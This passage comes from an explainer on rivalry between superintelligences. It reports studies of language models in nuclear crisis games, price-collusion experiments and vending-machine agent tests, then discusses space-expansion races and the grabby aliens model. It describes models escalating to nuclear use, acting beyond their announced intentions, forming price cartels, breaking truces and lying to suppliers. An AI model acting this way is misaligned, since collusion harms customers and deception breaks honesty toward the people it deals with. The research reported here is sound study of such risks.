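3. It wrote a public statement of what it intended to do and privately chose what it would really do.
4. The simulation revealed both actions at once. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, in proportion to the difference.
5. Both sides lost forces, and lost more of them in more violent turns.
6. An action at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong and becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident.

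A side won outright by gaining a large enough lead in territory. In games with a deadline, the side ahead at the deadline won.

The models chose among 30 actions. They saw a description of each but not its score, which measured how aggressive it was.

| Hidden score | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
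| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, demonstrations and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other became less aggressive only a quarter of the time. Gemini launched an all-out nuclear war once on purpose, and GPT-5.2 did so twice by accident after choosing less extreme actions.

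GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of eight when there was one. Without a deadline, its most aggressive action in a typical game was to move tactical nuclear weapons forward, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening cities. Claude Sonnet 4 did roughly what it had announced in 84 per cent of its milder actions, but went further than announced in 60 to 70 per cent of its more aggressive ones. A superintelligence that keeps its word when little is at stake might likewise break it when the stakes are high.

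The game's rules explain much of the violence. Fearon's argument that a deal is better than war depends on war destroying something both sides want. In this game, every gain in territory was the other side's loss, and neither side lost points for civilian deaths. A side could win by launching an all-out attack, but if both did so in the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction. A side that conceded while its rival advanced lost territory. Each side saw the other's announcement only after the turn ended, so a threat could not prevent the move it was aimed at.

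The instructions pushed the models in the same direction. In one scenario, the models read that backing down would lose them their allies. In another, they read that the side to strike first "will likely survive and dominate". In every game between a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. Fearon's theory predicts this, but Claude's reasoning shows that it had read in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again.

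These rules applied to all three models, so they cannot explain why the models behaved so differently. They do not fully explain the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour either, though Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines. A superintelligence that expects a rival to overtake it next month also faces a deadline, so calm behaviour in tests without one may be weak evidence of what it would do.

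These results are compatible with the high rates of cooperation in the earlier tournaments because the games differed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperated both scored well, while in the crises only one side could win. The models were also playing leaders in a story, with no lives at stake. Payne suggests that they may have learned from Cold War writing on strategy to treat small nuclear weapons as usable, or that they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev. A superintelligence would have real losses to consider, and might have learned much less of its strategy from human writing.

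### Price cartels

Cooperation between AIs may harm others. Companies in a cartel harm their customers by keeping prices high together, and two superintelligences might similarly harm humanity by sharing the world between themselves. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models setting prices for competing firms quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level on their own. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions strongly affected how high the prices went. The models set high prices partly to avoid a price war.

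Similar AI agents keep prices high more easily than dissimilar ones. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical agents that gave weight to future profits kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level when both ran on DeepSeek-R1, and 57 per cent above it when both ran on a closed model. Prices fell when the agents differed, for example in how much weight they gave to the future. This supports Drexler's advice to use many different AIs. But a difference in size could help keep prices high, because a smaller model sometimes followed the prices of a larger one. A weaker AI might similarly follow a superintelligence instead of restraining it.

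Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, has each model run a vending machine for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models compete at the same location. Reece (2026) relays an account of one game in which the models were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

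Suppose three sellers share 300 customers equally and each earns $65 by charging $2.15. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 and attracts all 300 customers earns $192, but if the others respond and competition pushes the price down to $1.60, each earns only $10. The undercutter gains if it can sell its stock before the others react, and Sol had told its rivals that they would all sell out within a couple of days. That may be why this cartel collapsed while the patient agents in the pricing experiments kept their prices up. Sol's rivals also had no way to enforce its promise. Claude Opus 5 broke truces with its competitors too, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

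Readiness to collude can change quickly between model versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Opus 5.5 faced different competitors, but that alone cannot explain the change, because the model rejected collusion in its own reasoning. It still lied to suppliers, so it had not become honest in general.

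The instructions here also encourage ruthlessness. BusinessDay reports that in a test of the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, the model was told to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". Opus 5.5's refusals are some evidence that developers can make AIs less willing to collude. But a model may refuse to fix the price of soft drinks because it has learned that price-fixing is illegal, and two superintelligences that had taken over every government would face no legal punishment.

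### Copies and strangers

An AI might be more willing to cooperate with a copy of itself than with a rival company's system. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in ten games, and 16 of them also played against one another. Most of those 16 cooperated no more with other models than with their own copies. This could be a response to how the partner plays rather than favouritism, since a cooperative model's copy also cooperates, while a different model may defect and prompt retaliation. Anthropic's leading models, for instance, always cooperated with a program that always cooperated, and cooperated much less with one that always defected.

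Payne's crisis games show that two AIs can come into serious conflict even when they are copies of the same model. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fought a nuclear war that was over in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. Each pair played only one game, though, and the two games had different scenarios.

*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) ran a cleaner test, changing only what models were told about their partners. The models played a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common fund that benefits everyone. Being told that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions by at most four points. Most models told to put the common good first gave less, and most told to be selfish gave more. The researchers suggest that the first group may have been wary of betrayal.

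Labels can also reduce cooperation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports this effect in models that could see which model family their teammates belonged to. The researchers established that the label itself was the cause by showing some models false labels.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), by contrast, some models cooperated because the researchers had told them how similarly their opponent reasoned. In one response, a model took 60 per cent similarity to mean a 60 per cent chance that the opponent would reach the same conclusion, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. With the payoffs from the earlier tournaments, cooperating then earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points on average. Defecting earns 1, because the opponent then defects whether or not it reaches the same conclusion. On this reasoning, cooperating is better whenever the similarity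 is above one third. This is a simple case of acausal coordination. In another response to the same figure, a model rejected the argument and defected, reasoning that a similar opponent would also see that defection was the better move.

In one experiment the models were told a teammate's model family, and in the other they were given a similarity figure. A similarity figure gives a model reason to expect the other to make the same choice. A family name marks a teammate as an insider or an outsider but gives little reason to expect this. Superintelligences that could inspect each other could measure their similarity themselves instead of relying on an experimenter's figure. Copies of one system would find that they were close to 100 per cent similar, but they would still cooperate only if they accepted the first response's reasoning and not the second's.

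## Does an early lead on Earth decide who gets the stars?

Almost everything that two superintelligences from Earth could compete for lies beyond Earth. The planet receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of roughly 250 billion stars in the Milky Way. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, estimates that the reachable universe contains about 10²² stars. Whoever settles a galaxy first may be able to hold it permanently. A superintelligence that lost Earth but reached other galaxies first would lose very little of what the two could compete for.

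A lead on Earth could help in the race for the stars by letting the leader launch earlier, or by giving it more energy and control over who else launches. Launching earlier matters much less than the other two advantages.

### Every reachable galaxy from one solar system

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could use the output of a single star to send self-replicating probes to every galaxy within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy any natural process and automate any task they can perform.

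In their plan, robots take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. New collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining needed to make more collectors. If each batch takes five years to make and put in orbit, dismantling the planet takes 31 years, with most of the material removed in the last four.

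The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire probes that travel to their target galaxies without stopping at stars along the way. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and much else from local material. For comparison, an acorn weighs about a gram and can grow into an oak. The rest of the probe is a rocket for slowing down. On arrival, the replicator builds a new swarm and sends probes to every star in that galaxy.

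| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time to power all the launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The paper's title comes from the fusion case. If the replicator had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious design from 1980, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of the swarm's output. That is still short compared with a journey of many millions of years.

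Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. At 99 per cent of light speed, a speck of dust hits an unshielded probe like a grenade. They calculate that about 31 probes must be sent to each of the farthest galaxies for one to arrive, and round this up to 40. The number of probes needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would require about 700 trillion per galaxy.

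The timetable for Mercury also looks too fast. Only a tenth of the energy beamed to the planet goes into lifting material off it. If most of the rest turned into heat there during the final four years, Mercury's surface would have to be more than 10,000 °C, hotter than the Sun's surface, to radiate it away. But a thousandth of the swarm would be enough to power the fusion launches in 250 days, and the asteroids contain more material than that would require.

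### Why the stronger side could take everything

Sandberg later asked what would happen if two groups from the same civilisation raced for the same targets. Suppose a group makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. Its probes then travel at

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. Say that one superintelligence has 60 units of resources and another has 40, and each makes 20 units into identical probes for the same galaxies. For the first, f is one third, and its probes travel at 94 per cent of light speed. For the second, f is one half, and its probes travel at 87 per cent. At a galaxy a million light years away, the first arrives about 94,000 years earlier, and it wins every other galaxy in the same way. A 60–40 division of the solar system has become a 100–0 division of everything beyond it.

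The weaker side could concentrate on half the galaxies, so that its probes travel at 97 per cent of light speed and get there first. But if the stronger side learned of this, it could concentrate its resources on the same galaxies and win them, leaving some others for later. The weaker side therefore has to launch in secret or pick its targets at random. If the rivals let each other read their code to avoid a war, both tactics would be much harder, which favours the stronger side.

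The stronger side's advantage shrinks as both sides approach the highest speed a probe can survive. Sandberg calculates that the thin gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube to the melting point of iron at about 99.7 per cent of light speed. Near such a limit, a side with more energy can send more probes but can't make them arrive earlier. The extra probes improve its chances of reaching each star first, but the weaker side will still win some. Even a weak side might get close to the limit, because one solar system's mass would be enough to send thousands of tonnes of probe to every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of light speed. A side with a thousandth of that mass could still send a few tonnes to each.

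These figures assume that matter can be converted entirely into energy, whereas fusion releases less than 0.4 per cent of the energy in its fuel's mass. With fusion alone, the probes in the 60–40 race would travel at about 12 and 9 per cent of light speed. The richer side would still win everything, but it would lose if the other side had much better technology, because 40 units converted entirely into energy provide far more than 60 units of fusion fuel.

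### What a head start is worth

Suppose a probe could leave now at speed v₁, or d years later at a higher speed v₂. If the target is L light years away and the speeds are fractions of light speed, the later probe arrives first when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

A probe travelling at 51 per cent of light speed instead of 50 reaches Alpha Centauri, 4.4 light years away, about two months sooner. Over 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way, it arrives 3,900 years sooner. Over a billion light years, a probe that leaves a year after another travelling near light speed can catch up by going only a billionth of light speed faster.

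A superintelligence six months behind on Earth could therefore still win the distant galaxies with very slightly better probes. Sandberg suggests that rational rivals might all wait until their technology stopped improving, and that the one with the most resources would then win. A weaker rival that foresaw this would have a reason to leave early and in secret.

A group that starts with fewer resources can also win by gathering more nearby before it launches. In Sandberg's example, two groups want a target 200 light years away. Group 1 has 80 per cent of the solar system's resources, launches at 83 per cent of light speed and needs 240 years. If Group 2 launched immediately, it could reach only 55 per cent of light speed and would need 361 years. It first spreads through the space around the Sun, which contains 0.004 solar systems' worth of resources per cubic light year. After about twelve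 years it has gathered roughly five solar systems' worth. It uses all of this to launch at almost 99 per cent of light speed and reaches the target 214 years after the start. Group 2 would lose if it gathered for less than seven years, because its probes would be too slow, or for more than 40, because they would leave too late.

Sandberg points out that Group 1 makes a serious mistake here, because it could have claimed the nearby resources itself. Group 2 must also use new resources almost at once. It wins by only 26 years, and Armstrong and Sandberg's plan suggests that turning a new star system into a launch site takes about 40 years, so Group 2 would lose with that delay. The delay would hardly matter over longer distances, since the faster launch saves about 380,000 years on a journey of two million light years.

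### Overtaking by going to space first

A race to the stars begins only if more than one power gets to launch. One power might prevent that by gaining control of the Earth first. If none does, one might still gain control of the Sun's energy and so be able to decide who leaves the solar system.

A power that was behind on Earth could try to overtake the leader during the second of these three stages. It would send machines to mine asteroids, build solar collectors from the material, and use the energy they collected to mine more. If both sides' collectors doubled in area every six months, a power that could invest only a tenth as much as the leader would stay level by starting 20 months earlier. Even a thousandth of a full Dyson swarm would supply billions of times as much power as the world uses now, so the leader's factories on Earth would soon matter little.

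The leader would have to let those 20 months pass, which seems unlikely. Machines that can copy themselves in space could probably do so on Earth too, so every power that had them would be hurrying to use them. The weaker power might hide its plans for a while. An asteroid-mining company has an innocent reason to build solar collectors, and very thin collectors are almost invisible when edge-on to Earth. But a superintelligence aware of this danger would watch the asteroids. If it were also much more intelligent than the system running the collectors, it might hack them and take control.

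A weaker power would gain less by ignoring the Sun and heading straight for another star. Without a swarm of solar collectors, it would have to push its spacecraft with lasers or carry enormous amounts of fuel. A rival that controlled the Sun's energy could block the laser beams or send faster probes to arrive first. It could also put its own collectors closest to the Sun, leaving everyone else's in the shade.

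### Blocking launches and dividing the sky

A leader that could stop its rivals from launching would not have to win a race, but it would have to stop every launch. Firing one of the five-kilogram antimatter probes would take about as much energy as the world now uses in three days, leaving aside the difficulty of making its fuel. If even one such probe got through, a superintelligence that was losing on Earth could start again in another galaxy.

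Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) argue in *Outrunning the law* that a group fleeing a stronger one could escape fairly easily once it could make full use of whatever material it found. It could leave at a large fraction of light speed, or send probes in so many directions that nobody could follow them all. If a fugitive travelling close to light speed has a year's head start, a pursuer faster by a billionth of light speed must travel about a billion light years to catch up, and it must also know which way the fugitive went.

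The surest way to keep a rival superintelligence from escaping into space is to get everywhere first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a dominant group that fills other galaxies with "police probes" only to stop anyone else from settling there. A superintelligence aligned with humanity might have to do the same to confine a misaligned one, even if humans didn't want to leave the solar system.

Rivals could also agree on shares before anyone launched. In the 60–40 race the weaker side gets nothing, so almost any share would be better. The stronger side expects to win everything, so it will offer a share only if the weaker side can still harm it, for example by starting a war on Earth or launching in secret. The weaker side therefore has to make a deal early, while it can still carry out these threats.

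The two sides could easily divide the sky in half, but enforcing the division would be very hard. If settlers 100,000 light years away took a galaxy that belonged to the other side, nobody at home could find out for 100,000 years. A force sent to punish them would take at least another 100,000 years to arrive.

By then the settlers might be impossible to remove. Sandberg assumes in his model that nobody can seize resources once someone has claimed them, because a losing defender could destroy them and the attacker would have used up its own resources for nothing. This would deter an attacker that wanted the resources for itself, but not one that wanted to punish a cheat or get rid of a dangerous neighbour. If the assumption does hold, settlers who broke the agreement would be as safe as those who kept it.

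Sandberg concludes that the parties need ground rules before they lose contact with each other. He thinks most of the value of resources comes from using them in the very distant future, and that using them up too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰.

One solution is to build the rules into the probes. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, as few as two rounds of copying separate the original civilisation from its most distant colonies, so the instructions have little chance to change. Two superintelligences could design the probes together and check them before launch, much as they would design a joint successor in a values handshake. Each would still have to make sure the other did not secretly launch its own probe.

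### Do values that favour expansion win?

The race might also select for particular values. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who travel from star to star, want different things and are free to act on what they want. Whoever reaches an empty star system first owns it. Colonists who spend resources on anything other than getting ahead fall behind, so after many generations the colonists at the frontier are those who move as fast as they can without dying out.

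In this model, the number of colonists at the frontier never grows, although every colony launches many ships. If more than one ship from each colony regularly survived to found a new colony, some colonists could trade a little of that growth for speed and pull ahead of everyone else. Colonists keep making this trade until, on average, only one ship from each colony succeeds. They use up whatever they find to keep up, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly.

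In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate as little as animals do, competition will determine what kind of colonists survive.

Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of selection needs many generations. If probes fly directly to their target galaxies and then to the stars within them, there are only a few generations, so ruthless colonists have little time to displace the others.

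Reaching high speeds may also take too little energy to use up much of the universe. According to Sandberg, a civilisation could power an extreme speed, far beyond what probes made of ordinary matter could survive, with the energy from a region only 464 times as wide as the one it would need for 87 per cent of light speed. One solar system is enough for 87 per cent. A region 464 times as wide has about 100 million times the volume, so the extreme speed would use at most about 100 million solar systems, or 0.04 per cent of the stars in the Milky Way. Racers would use much more only if they were already at the speed limit and kept launching extra probes in the hope of getting lucky.

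A gentler superintelligence could therefore behave like a ruthless one until it had reached its last galaxy, and only then use its resources for something worthwhile. Each probe would need to carry a few extra instructions. If these slowed it by a trillionth, it would arrive about four days late after ten billion light years. That delay could lose a perfectly predictable race, but small chance differences in launch and route would affect arrival times far more.

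The strategy-stealing assumption is that an agent with good values can copy whatever works for its competitors and differ only in how it finally uses the resources it gains. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this may well be false. In his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), he separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is a wasteful race between agents with different goals, such as an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants happy people. Both would prefer to waste less, so they can gain from an agreement. The second is that some agents might want growth and consumption for their own sake, which Carlsmith calls "locust-like" values. These agents would have no reason to agree to consume less.

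How much this matters depends on how much speed the burning adds. If burning a galaxy made a probe one per cent faster, the probe would arrive about ten million years earlier after a billion light years, and a superintelligence that wanted to keep the galaxy could not compete. If Sandberg is right that high speed takes few resources, the gentler side could go nearly as fast. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives about an 80 per cent chance that defending resources in space is easier than taking them, and estimates that leaving locust-like agents unchecked would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value.

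Good values could be a handicap in other ways. A superintelligence that refuses to lie or to harm bystanders has fewer options, and one that protects human bodies has something fragile to defend. Caution may be the most serious handicap in a race, because a careful superintelligence might think for a century before starting something it could never undo. Over a billion light years, it could make up for that century if its probes were faster than its rival's by a ten-millionth of light speed, but it would never catch up if the rival's probes were already travelling as fast as probes can.

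Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require someone to keep locust-like agents from arising or growing strong. He finds this frightening, since the power to do it could also be used to impose a tyranny or end all change. These agents would have to be stopped before the first launch, while everyone was still within reach. A superintelligence in full control of the Earth could do this alone, but evenly matched rivals would need an agreement that none of them ever broke.

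## When, if ever, would an expanding superintelligence meet aliens?

A superintelligence with no rival on Earth could still meet one from another planet as it expanded into space. When they met would depend on how far apart they started and how fast each spread.

Suppose that expanding civilisations arise at random places, with on average one in every cube of space a billion light years across. The mean distance from each to its nearest neighbour is

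d = 0.554 / ρ^(1/3)

where ρ is the number per cubic billion light years, so here d is about 0.55 billion light years. If two neighbours at that distance both set out today at half the speed of light, the gap between them closes at the full speed of light, and they meet after about 550 million years. The expansion of space adds only about 10 million years to this. If one of them had set out 200 million years earlier, it would already have crossed 100 million light years, and they would meet 450 million years from now. With a thousandth as many civilisations, the distance would be only ten times as long.

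A "civilisation" in these calculations is anything that expands, including a misaligned AI. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson describes a self-improving AI with a crude goal that somebody switches on without enough safeguards, and that has no reason to stop at the edge of its home galaxy. He later added that even if most aliens had no worldly ambitions, their accidents with AI could be among the largest things visible in the universe. An expanding superintelligence might therefore meet another superintelligence that had killed its makers.

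### Why humans seem to be early

The best-known estimate of how many expanding civilisations there are comes from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). It starts from the argument that humans appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that aliens explain why.

They use a model that Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. Evolution had to pass through several steps to produce humans, perhaps including the first life and the first complex life. A step is hard if it would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes n hard steps within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 2⁶ = 64 times as likely to produce something like humans. Cancer researchers use the same formula, because a human cell typically needs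 six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous.

Earth's history gives a rough idea of n. On the few planets that complete every hard step in time, the steps tend to be evenly spaced over the available time, although some may be much harder than others. Earth should be able to support complex life for another 1.1 billion years, giving a total habitable period of about 5.4 billion years. If e hard steps have happened here, the average gap is 5.4/(e + 1) billion years, so a final gap of 1.1 billion years implies about four steps. Life seems to have appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which implies 12 or 13. Hanson and his co-authors use six as a middle estimate and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible. The evidence is weak because it comes from two gaps on one planet, and the first gap could easily be half or twice as long.

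About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If their planets can support advanced life, the formula makes civilisations far more likely to appear there, and nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future. With six hard steps, at most about a tenth of all civilisations would have appeared by now, even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. The paper's abstract claims that more than 99 per cent should appear after today unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet lasts 50 billion years, but the calculation for 10-billion-year planets does not support so high a figure.

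Hanson and his co-authors propose an explanation for why humans appeared so early: fast-expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty galaxies where later ones could arise. Humans would then be early compared with all the civilisations that could arise if the universe stayed empty, but not compared with those that actually do.

### The grabby aliens model

In this model, a grabby civilisation expands in every direction at a constant speed, visibly changes the space it takes, and continues until it meets another. The chance that one has started in a given small region by time t after the Big Bang is (t/k)ⁿ, unless another civilisation has already taken the region, in which case no new one can start there. The model has only three adjustable numbers: the power n, the constant k (which sets how common the civilisations are), and the speed of expansion.

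The power comes from the hard steps. To estimate k, Hanson and his co-authors assume that if humans ever become grabby, they will do so within about ten million years, and that our place and time are typical for a civilisation about to expand. Today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, is then roughly a random draw from the dates when such civilisations begin. They argue that this estimate works even if humans never expand. Similarly, someone on a strange planet could estimate its gravity from how high they could jump, even if they never jumped.

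The speed is estimated from the fact that we see no aliens. Suppose a grabby civilisation starts a billion light years away and expands at half the speed of light. Its light takes a billion years to reach us and its frontier takes two billion, so we could see it coming for a billion years. At 90 per cent of light speed, we would have only about 110 million years between seeing it and losing our galaxy to it. If aliens already hold much of the universe and we cannot see them, they probably expand fast. The data are strong evidence against speeds below about a third of light speed.

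Hanson and his co-authors used these numbers to simulate a universe with 100 million possible starting points placed at random, and removed every one that fell inside the territory of an earlier civilisation. From those that remained, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

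| | Six hard steps, half light speed | Twelve hard steps, three quarters of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a meeting is 1% within | 19 million years | 6 million years |
| 25% within | 490 million years | 190 million years |
| 75% within | 2.2 billion years | 880 million years |

The shorter waits in the last column come mainly from the larger number of hard steps, which makes civilisations arise closer together in time. Expansion speed has little effect on the wait because the model fits the number of civilisations to today's date, so if they expand faster, they must also be farther apart.

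The twelve-step column fits our empty sky better than the six-step column. With six steps and half the speed of light, more than three quarters of new civilisations could already see another when they began, so our view would be unusual. With twelve steps and three quarters of the speed of light, more than a quarter would see nothing, as we do.

These results changed between versions of the paper. The first preprint, *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens* (2021), put the controlled share of the universe at over a third and suggested one grabby civilisation per ten million or more galaxies. The published paper has one per million galaxies, which would put the nearest one less than half as far away. Most of the galaxies counted are small, so a million of them contain about as many stars as a thousand Milky Ways.

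If the model is right, aliens would confine a superintelligence from Earth to a tiny part of the space it could otherwise take. The largest expected territory, thirty million galaxies, would fill about 15 cubic billion light years. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 19,500 cubic billion light years that a probe travelling at nearly light speed could in principle reach. The border would still be hundreds of millions of light years from Earth.

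### What a late start costs

The grabby aliens model adds the hard steps to Olson's earlier work. Olson had noticed that expanding civilisations fill space much as bubbles of steam fill boiling water. Each starts at a random point and grows until it runs into others. If the bubbles' volumes add up to V times the volume of space, counting overlaps more than once, the share of space that no bubble has reached is e^(−V). When V is 0.7, about half of space is still empty, rather than 30%, because some bubbles overlap.

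Only the civilisations that expand matter here, because even if 999 in every thousand stay at home, the remaining one can still take the galaxies around them. Olson also assumes that every civilisation reaches the limits of technology before it begins to expand, so none arrives later with much better weapons and takes a galaxy back.

According to *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017), when two of these bubbles meet, each civilisation keeps the galaxies it reached first. The border between them runs through the points that both frontiers reach at the same moment. It is a hyperboloid, a surface that curves around the civilisation that started later. The border is thin because filling a galaxy with machines takes less time than travelling to the next one.

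Suppose a young civilisation is about to expand when it sees another that has just begun to do so, at a distance of 2C. By then the light is old, and the other civilisation has been expanding for as long as the light took to arrive. If both expand at the same speed v, as a fraction of light speed, the young one ends up with a volume of

(π/3)(1 − v)[3Cv²X²(1 + v) + 2v³X³ − C³(1 − v)²(1 + v)]

Here X is 16.7 billion light years, the farthest that light leaving today can ever travel, measured in present-day distances. For two civilisations three billion light years apart, the formula gives these results, in cubic billion light years:

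| Speed of both | Young civilisation's volume if alone | Volume with the older neighbour | Share it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of light speed | 530 | 290 | 55% |
| 50% | 2,440 | 860 | 35% |
| 74% | 7,910 | 1,350 | 17% |
| 90% | 14,220 | 910 | 6% |
| 99% | 18,930 | 120 | 0.6% |

Faster travel helps the young civilisation only up to about 74 per cent of light speed. Beyond that, it loses more to its neighbour's head start than it gains from its own speed. At 99 per cent, the neighbour's frontier arrives soon after the light that first reveals it, so the young civilisation has almost no time to claim anything on that side.

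A civilisation with two older neighbours can be trapped, meaning it runs into a border in every direction. If both neighbours are three billion light years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this happens at expansion speeds above 76 per cent of light speed. If they are on opposite sides of the sky, 29 per cent is enough.

Humans have not seen any such neighbour, so if a visible civilisation exists three billion light years away, its light has not reached us yet and its head start is smaller than the table assumes. If it and a superintelligence from Earth set out at the same moment, both at 90 per cent of light speed, the superintelligence from Earth would keep 57 per cent of the volume it could have had alone, instead of 6 per cent.

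A delay of a few years on Earth would hardly change where the two sides meet. If both travel at half the speed of light, leaving ten years late moves the nearest part of the border between them by only two and a half light years.

### Too far apart to meet

Two expanding civilisations may never meet, because the accelerating expansion of space limits how far each can travel. At close to light speed, a civilisation could reach places up to 16.7 billion light years away. This reachable universe has about 4.5 per cent of the volume of the observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us.

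A civilisation's reach is proportional to its speed. At half light speed it can travel about 8.35 billion light years, so two civilisations that start today will never meet if they are more than 16.7 billion light years apart. Neighbours would be that far apart on average if the observable universe held only about 15 civilisations. At close to light speed, each can travel twice as far, and that number falls to about two.

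These calculations assume that probes keep up their speed, for instance by stopping to collect energy. Coasting probes gradually slow down relative to the galaxies they pass, so they don't get as far. Civilisations that start billions of years from now will also have fewer galaxies within reach.

If expanding civilisations are rarer than this, most of them never meet another, and a hostile superintelligence from Earth could probably take everything within its reach. Parts of it might still see distant aliens, because light travels farther than probes.

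### Is there anyone to meet?

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that we should not be surprised to find ourselves alone. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the lack of any sign of aliens. Many estimates of the number of civilisations multiply single best guesses for quantities such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. The paper instead uses a range of possible values for each quantity, because some are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

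Suppose, for example, that a galaxy has 100 billion stars, and that there is an even chance that civilisations arise around one star in a billion and an even chance that they arise around one in 10²⁰. The expected number of civilisations is 50, but there is about a 50% chance that the galaxy has none. An empty sky should therefore not surprise us, and seeing one should make us think civilisations are rarer than we had supposed.

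Critics of Hanson give another reason to doubt that intelligent aliens exist. In a letter to the journal *Inference*, they argue that human evolution followed such a peculiar path that no alien would resemble us more than a chimpanzee or a frog does. If so, "advanced life" describes only one species, and it makes little sense to ask how often it appears elsewhere. But aliens need not resemble humans to build a machine that copies itself, so the objection would be stronger if only a humanlike mind could do this.

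Much also depends on what we may conclude from the fact that we exist. Two rules give very different answers:

- **The self-sampling assumption** has us reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers of some chosen kind who actually exist. It favours theories on which our situation is typical.
- **The self-indication assumption** has us reason as if we were a random pick from all the observers who might have existed. It favours theories on which there are more observers like us. If one theory implies ten civilisations like ours and another implies a thousand, and they are otherwise equally plausible, the second becomes a hundred times as likely.

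Tristan Cook applied both rules to an extended version of the grabby aliens model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022). Under the self-indication assumption, he is almost certain that many grabby civilisations will arise in the region we could affect. Only the fact that we see no aliens keeps the estimate from being even higher. Under the self-sampling assumption, he is about 85 per cent confident that none will arise there.

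Lukas Finnveden had reached a similar result in 2019 using the self-indication assumption. He estimated that if humans left the galaxy, they would almost certainly meet aliens, and that on average 95 per cent of the reachable universe would be taken by the time they arrived.

Awkwardly, someone who accepted the self-indication assumption could become nearly certain that the universe is crowded before seeing any astronomical evidence, because a crowded universe contains more people like them. The assumption also suggests that few civilisations like ours go on to expand, because many can then exist without filling our sky. In the world that best fits Cook's version of the assumption, only 2.5 per cent expand. An AI that destroyed its makers would usually expand in their place, so such disasters cannot easily explain why the other 97.5 per cent do not.

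Cook also considers what to do, as distinct from what to believe. If thousands of civilisations face the same choice and reason alike, one civilisation's decision in effect settles what they all do. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should therefore give more weight to worlds with many such civilisations. But expanding civilisations leave less room for one another, so the choice matters most in a world where they are fairly rare. Cook's example has about 150 in a volume the size of the observable universe.

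The estimates in the table below differ by a factor of thousands. The distances are calculated by assuming that civilisations are scattered at random, and the waits by assuming that two neighbours set out today at half the speed of light.

| Estimate | Expanding civilisations per observable universe | Mean distance to the nearest | Time until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
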